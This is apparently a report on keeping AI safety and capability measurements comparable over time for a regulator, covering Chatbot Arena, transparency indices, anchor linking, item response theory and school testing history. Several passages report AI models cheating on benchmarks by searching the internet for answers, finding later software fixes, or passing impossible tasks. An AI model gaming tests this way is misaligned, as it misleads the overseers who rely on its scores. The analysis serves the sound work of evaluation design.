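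To test how useful such data are, the team trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training material that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and on a set of difficult questions from the site, for which an AI judge compared their answers with another model's.

| Share of training material from Chatbot Arena | Comparisons won on Arena questions | MMLU score |
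|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of comparisons won more than doubled, while the score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. The evidence does not quite establish this, because a model can get better at conversation without learning more facts, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. But the result does show that a company can prepare for a changing test if it knows what kind of questions to expect. The same result follows from the model of randomised benchmarks, in which the developer learns a little from every round. Chatbot Arena changed its questions without making them unpredictable, so it offered only part of the protection that rotation can provide.

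Chatbot Arena's rankings also became less comparable over time because users' questions changed. The share of questions in English fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, while the share about mathematics and programming rose. The site calculates a model's score from its wins and losses against other models, using a method that assumes conditions stay the same. But it had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, so their scores mostly reflected old questions.

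In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks and removed one model halfway through. The removal altered the final ranking of all four. A regulator that ranks developers could have the same problem if it retires old agents while changing the scenarios.

Two of the team's proposed remedies would suit a regulator. The Arena would publish every score, including those of private versions, and would limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Both would reduce the benefit of repeated attempts, which changing the questions would not remove.

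### The same model under different conditions

Even with fixed questions, a score depends on the tools a model has during the test. NIST reports that the data company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software, agents found information about later versions of the software in which people had fixed the faults. Huang and colleagues use the same benchmark to measure autonomy, so an agent that cheats on it will look more capable and raise the loss-of-control score.

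The way a tester asks the questions also affects how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both had covered. HELM shows a model a few worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed none. The two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks, but only 0.25 on the other four, where a model writes its own answer and a program looks for an exact match. The lower correlation is probably because the models formatted their answers differently. Three models are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large.

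The software around an agent could have a similar effect. Suppose one developer's agent passes 70% of tasks with the tester's standard software and 90% with software built for it, while a rival's agent passes 80% with the standard software. The rival is ahead when both use the standard software, but the first developer can claim the lead by quoting its 90%. The standard software makes agents easier to compare, while the adapted software better shows what the first agent can do when people build suitable software around it.

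The choice of safety test conditions can hide danger. When Huang and colleagues turned on a mode in which some Qwen models reason at length before answering, the models' motive scores rose by 18% to 33%. A developer could lower its risk figure by submitting the version without reasoning and then selling the one with it. A regulator would need to fix the mode, tools and internet access in advance and publish them with the score. It would also need a second result under the most favourable conditions to see what a determined user could get from the agent.

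NIST describes a way to detect cheating without having to spot it in the logs. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so every pass was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. A regulator could mix a few impossible tasks into each round of tests and use the pass rate on them as an audit measure, though this would work only until models learned to recognise such tasks.

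### An index of company openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company discloses, such as where the training data came from or how it reports misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the three published editions.

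| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | New 100 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

The averages rise by 21 points and then fall by 17, but no two of the three are directly comparable. The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the method of collecting information changed. In 2024, companies could disclose previously unpublished information in their reports, and they added information on about 17 indicators on average. Much of the rise was real, because the new information became public. But some of that information was easy to supply. For example, several companies clarified that they did not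 use human labour to create training data.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rewrote its indicators in 2025. It merged several on risks and limitations, regrouped those on data to cover more ways of acquiring it, added a group of seven on monitoring after release, and made several indicators stricter. Wan and colleagues describe the lower average score that year as a deterioration. Stanford University (2025) is more careful and notes the changed criteria when reporting the fall.

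The list of companies changed too. xAI and Midjourney joined the index in 2025 and scored 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 46 instead of 41, so they account for roughly 5 points of the 17-point drop. The rest comes from the new indicators, other changes to the list and real changes in conduct, and the averages don't show how much each contributed.

Differences between companies are more informative. From 2024 to 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. All four supplied their own reports in both years, so the method of collection does not explain the differences. A stricter standard that affected everyone equally would not explain them either, although the new indicators may have suited some companies better than others. Mistral's loss of 37 points is harder to interpret because it submitted a report in 2024, but the researchers had to search for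 the information themselves in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

Rankings can also stay comparable when the indicators change, if the new indicators don't favor particular companies. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Changes this large are unlikely to come only from the new questions. The 2025 average, by contrast, is close to the 2023 average partly by coincidence, since the two editions scored different sets of companies on different questions.

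Comparisons between years are most reliable for individual facts. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a step backwards under any set of indicators. A regulator that changes its indicators could still track each one it keeps, even when total scores are no longer comparable.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can be gamed like other disclosure measures, because a company earns the point on risk thresholds by publishing them, however lax they are. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, five of the largest developers, all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one, much like firms that do just enough to stay within a limit. No company disclosed enough to satisfy a new indicator on the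 overlap between a model's training data and the questions used to test it.

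## Keeping a trend when the measure changes

A regulator compares developers' safety scores within a year to decide which developers need closer oversight, and compares each developer's scores across years to see whether its risk is falling. Changing the test scenarios does little harm to comparisons within a year if every developer faces the same new ones, although these may happen to suit one agent better than another.

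Comparisons over time are less reliable, because a lower breach rate may mean only that the new scenarios are easier. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same agents on both versions of a benchmark, which is a form of linking, or else treating the versions as separate series.

### Repeated questions and overlap periods

All linking keeps something the same while the rest changes. One method repeats some of the questions, which test designers call anchors. Suppose last year's agent broke rules in 4% of runs, both on the anchors and on the other scenarios. This year's agent breaks them in 3% of runs on the same anchors and in 2% on the new scenarios. The drop from 4% to 3% on the anchors is a real improvement. If the new scenarios were as hard as the old ones, the agent should have broken rules in about 3% of those runs too. The further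 drop to 2% therefore comes from easier scenarios, and the regulator would report 3%.

The other method is an overlap period, in which the regulator runs the old and the new test on the same agents. With one agent it learns only the difference between the tests at one level of safety. With several, it can fit a line

new score = α + β × old score

where α is a constant shift and β the slope. If β is 1, the regulator can convert old scores by adding a constant. If β isn't 1, the new test stretches or squeezes the differences between agents, and a trend changes speed when the test changes.

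In January 2026, METR changed the set of tasks it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. After the change, the horizon's estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considers the better set worth the change.

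Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, linked the old and new versions using seven AI systems that had results on both. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. That slope alone would shorten a doubling time of 109 days to about 90, which suggests that the conversion accounts for nearly all of the apparent acceleration.

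A link based on seven systems is weak, though. The slope could plausibly lie between 1.02 and 1.39, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems. The slope also depends on the scale. For six systems with results on both the MMLU exam and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, it was about 1 on one common scale, 1.3 on plain percentages and nearly 2 on a logarithmic scale.

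### The reading scores that fell in 1986

Repeating the same questions isn't enough to keep a trend if other parts of the assessment change. The designers of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal American test that researchers use to check state scores, learned this in 1986 after changing several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a single testing period in spring instead of three over the school year.

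*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results suggesting that 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse at reading since 1984, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Officials held the results back. Most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, thought the declines were real.

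Officials tested the explanation by examining pupils again in 1988. According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis found that scores had dipped slightly at all three ages in 1986 and returned to their 1984 level in 1988. It attributed the large declines mainly to pupils having met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The analysts admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and officials again left 1986 out of the published trend. Their report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

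More testing conditions can change in an AI test than in a reading test. Besides the agent's tools and internet access, the regulator would have to keep the time limit, the order of the scenarios, the AI judge and the text of the anchors the same.

The American assessment has two parts. A long-term series repeats old questions to track change, and a main assessment follows what schools currently teach. Campbell (1996), in *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress*, warns that readers cannot compare the two sets of results directly because the questions differ. The design requires a second set of tests, with about 31,000 pupils in the 1994 trend sample alone. In 2004 officials modernised even the long-term series, and gave the old and new versions side by side that year to connect them.

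If the two series diverge, the difference is informative. Suppose an agent's breach rate keeps falling on a frozen set of scenarios but rises on a current one. The developer may have fixed the old problems while the agent's new abilities created others. A regulator with only one series would see only the fall or only the rise.

### How link errors add up

Every conversion between versions is an estimate, and its uncertainty is called link error. If each change of test adds an independent error of typically 1 point, the errors partly cancel, and after four changes the total is typically

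√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 points

If each change to the measure introduces an independent error of typically 1 point, the total error in the trend is typically about 2 points after four changes and 3 points after nine. If every error is 1 point in the same direction, four changes add 4 points.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes link errors for PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) lists errors from 1.51 points, for science between 2015 and 2018, to 7.77 points, for reading between 2003 and 2018. The largest error is more than a third of what pupils of that age gain in a year of school, which is about 20 points according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

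The error in a country's change between two rounds combines three parts:

√(sampling error in the first round² + sampling error in the second² + link error²)

Suppose a country's average reading score has a sampling error of 2.5 points in both 2015 and 2018. The link error between those years was 3.93 points, so the combined error in the change is about 5.3 points, and the score must change by more than 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Without the link error, the threshold would be about 7 points. Testing every pupil would remove the sampling error, but the threshold would still be almost 8 points.

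PISA's link errors do not grow steadily with time. For reading, the error between 2000 and 2018 is 4.04, about the same as between 2015 and 2018. The OECD rescores each earlier round with the current method and compares countries' new averages with the ones it originally published, rather than adding up a chain of conversions. An AI regulator that kept the full logs of old runs could similarly rescore them whenever it replaced its AI judge.

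Link error doesn't affect some comparisons over time. If a conversion wrongly shifts the whole scale by 4 points, it shifts boys' and girls' scores equally, so the change in the gap between them is unaffected. A regulator could therefore be more confident that one developer is catching up with another than that either is getting safer. For loss of control, whether developers are getting safer matters more, because all of them could be getting worse together.

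### Different tests on one scale

Anchors and overlaps become hard to manage when many agents have taken many different tests. Item response theory handles this with a statistical model of how likely each test-taker is to pass each question, or "item". Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models that connect a trait nobody can observe with the answers people give. In the common two-parameter version,

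probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's level on the trait, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates test-takers above that difficulty from those below. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%.

Suppose passing means following the rules, and an anchor scenario has discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. Last year's agent passed it 88% of the time, which gives θ = 2. This year's agent passes it 95% of the time, so θ = 3. If this year's agent also passes a new scenario with the same discrimination 88% of the time, that scenario's b must be 1. The raw score is the same as last year's, but the new scenario is harder, so the agent has improved.

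The anchor is essential because the model has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged. If new agents took only new scenarios, nothing would connect this year's scale to last year's.

The theory also helps in choosing anchors. The information a question provides is proportional to a² × p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the chance of passing. A scenario that an agent passes half the time provides about 13 times as much information as one it passes 98% of the time, if both discriminate equally well.

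Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each, under 2% of the whole set, reproduced the full results with typical errors of about 4 to 7 points out of 100. Random sets of the same size did only a little worse. The researchers also found that one scale was not enough, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to over-refuse, as in the study by Desai and colleagues, while truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal. A regulator that put everything on one scale could mistake a change in the mix of questions for a change in safety, so it should link the tests for each kind of behaviour separately.

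School testers usually have thousands of test-takers, while a regulator may have ten agents. When a standard fit was applied to half of the models on one benchmark, the 25 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on the other half. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

The largest working example for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which treats each benchmark as one large question with its own difficulty and slope, and connects benchmarks through models tested on several of them. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with three or fewer scores. It fixed the scale's zero point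 by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0.

The index can follow progress long after a single benchmark has saturated, but it has drawbacks for a regulator. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly when other models' results arrive, because the index fits all the data together. A developer fined for missing a limit by a tenth of a point could later turn out to have met it. Estimates for new benchmarks are also uncertain, since few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think that their method overstates how difficult those benchmarks are. Epoch AI also acknowledges that gaming of the benchmarks carries over into the index, so linking several gamed benchmarks gives a long, smooth trend that is still too favourable.

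*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* instead rates how demanding each question is and places models on that scale, so adding a model doesn't move the others. The result then depends on the quality of the ratings. The statistical fit can also affect results. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales instead of the one in Epoch's index. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the estimated dates for AI overtaking groups of people by months to years.

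### Anchors that leak or go stale

Anchors are hard to keep secret because the regulator has to reuse them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes testing all AI models at the same time on undisclosed questions and then discarding the questions. This protects comparisons between models in the same year, but it leaves no repeated questions to link one year's results to the next.

A leaked anchor does more damage than an ordinary leaked question. Suppose the developer learns the anchors and trains on them. Its breach rate on them drops from 4% to 2%, but its rate on everything else stays at 4%. The regulator would conclude that the agent had become safer and the new scenarios were harder, and would convert the true 4% on the new scenarios into a false 2%. Developers benefit only from leaks that make their agents look safer, so the errors at each change go in the same direction and add up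 instead of cancelling out. The regulator's repeated testing also makes leaks more likely every year.

Testers check whether an anchor question has become easier for new test-takers than for old ones at the same overall level. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) did this for ten benchmarks that anchor a price index for AI services. It could test nine of them across calendar years, and six of those behaved differently over time. Leaked questions are one possible reason. It could not run a stricter check, comparing models from before and after each benchmark's release, on seven of the ten because there were no earlier models.

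Anchors also become too easy over time, even if they never leak. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and Ho and colleagues write that this often takes only months. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If an agent passes every anchor, the regulator knows only that the agent is at least as good as the hardest anchor requires.

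A regulator can store an old AI agent and run it on new scenarios, whereas schools cannot bring back the pupils of 1984 to sit a new exam. The old agent then serves as the anchor, so the regulator does not have to reuse scenarios. The stored agent cannot learn from a leak because its training has ended. Costa similarly calls for a panel of models with downloadable weights that testers would rerun regularly.

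The regulator would need a copy of the old agent on its own computers, or a promise from the developer to keep it unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to check such a promise by comparing a model's answers to 500 selected questions with its stored earlier answers. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models, in a test where nobody tried to fool it. Old agents also become less useful as anchors when new scenarios involve tools they cannot use.

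### A design for the invented developer

These methods work better together. Suppose the regulator writes a small secret core of scenarios and keeps it fixed, and each year draws a new set of rotating scenarios. Every year it carries out three sets of runs:

- the new agent on the core, 1,000 runs
- the new agent on this year's rotating scenarios, 3,000 runs
- last year's agent, stored unchanged, on the same rotating scenarios, 3,000 runs

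The last set, the overlap, raises the total from 4,000 runs to 7,000 and lets the regulator publish the rotating scenarios after use, so that outsiders can check them.

The core gives a direct comparison between any two years. The overlap compares each agent only with the one before it, so for a longer period the regulator has to add up the yearly changes. At a breach rate of about 4%, the typical error in the difference between two agents with n runs each is

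√(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / n)

which is about 0.9 percentage points for the core and 0.5 for one overlap. After four changes, the errors of the overlaps add up to 0.5 × √4, or 1 point. A weighted average of the two methods, with more weight on the more precise one, beats either alone.

The table shows the smallest real fall in the breach rate, in percentage points, that the regulator would detect four times out of five. This is about 2.8 times the typical error.

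| Changes of scenarios | Core alone | Overlaps alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

From one year to the next, the design could therefore detect a fall from 4% to about 2.8%, but it would often miss one from 4% to 3.5%. Over four changes, it could reliably detect only a fall from 4% to about 2.1% or lower. At first, most of the precision comes from the overlaps, and the core keeps the error from growing without limit. The design can distinguish two developers that face the same 4,000 runs in the same year if their rates differ by about 1.2 percentage points, however often the scenarios have changed.

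These figures are optimistic because they treat every run as independent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, with typically eight attempts at each task. Repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. If the regulator ran each scenario ten times and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.1 after accounting for the difficulty that both agents share, the 1.2 points would become 1.7. Adding up changes in points also assumes that each year's scenarios are about equally hard. If one set is twice as hard, the regulator should compare ratios instead, since a fall from 8% to 4% on the harder set may be the same improvement as a fall from 4% to 2% on the other.

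The regulator could easily miss a leak of the core. In a single year, the difference between the core's trend and the overlap's has a typical error of about 1 point, so if a leak halved the core's breach rate from 4% to 2%, the regulator would notice only about half the time. It should therefore run the core only on its own computers and start a second core before the first one leaks or saturates. The American investigators recommended using new questions for a long-term trend only after two consecutive assessments, so the regulator would need to start the second core at least two years before relying on it.

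The trend gets harder to follow as agents improve and breaches become rarer. At a breach rate of 0.4%, 4,000 runs produce about 16 breaches, and if the rate doubled the next year, the regulator would miss the increase about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 5,700 runs of each agent, or more if the runs are not independent.
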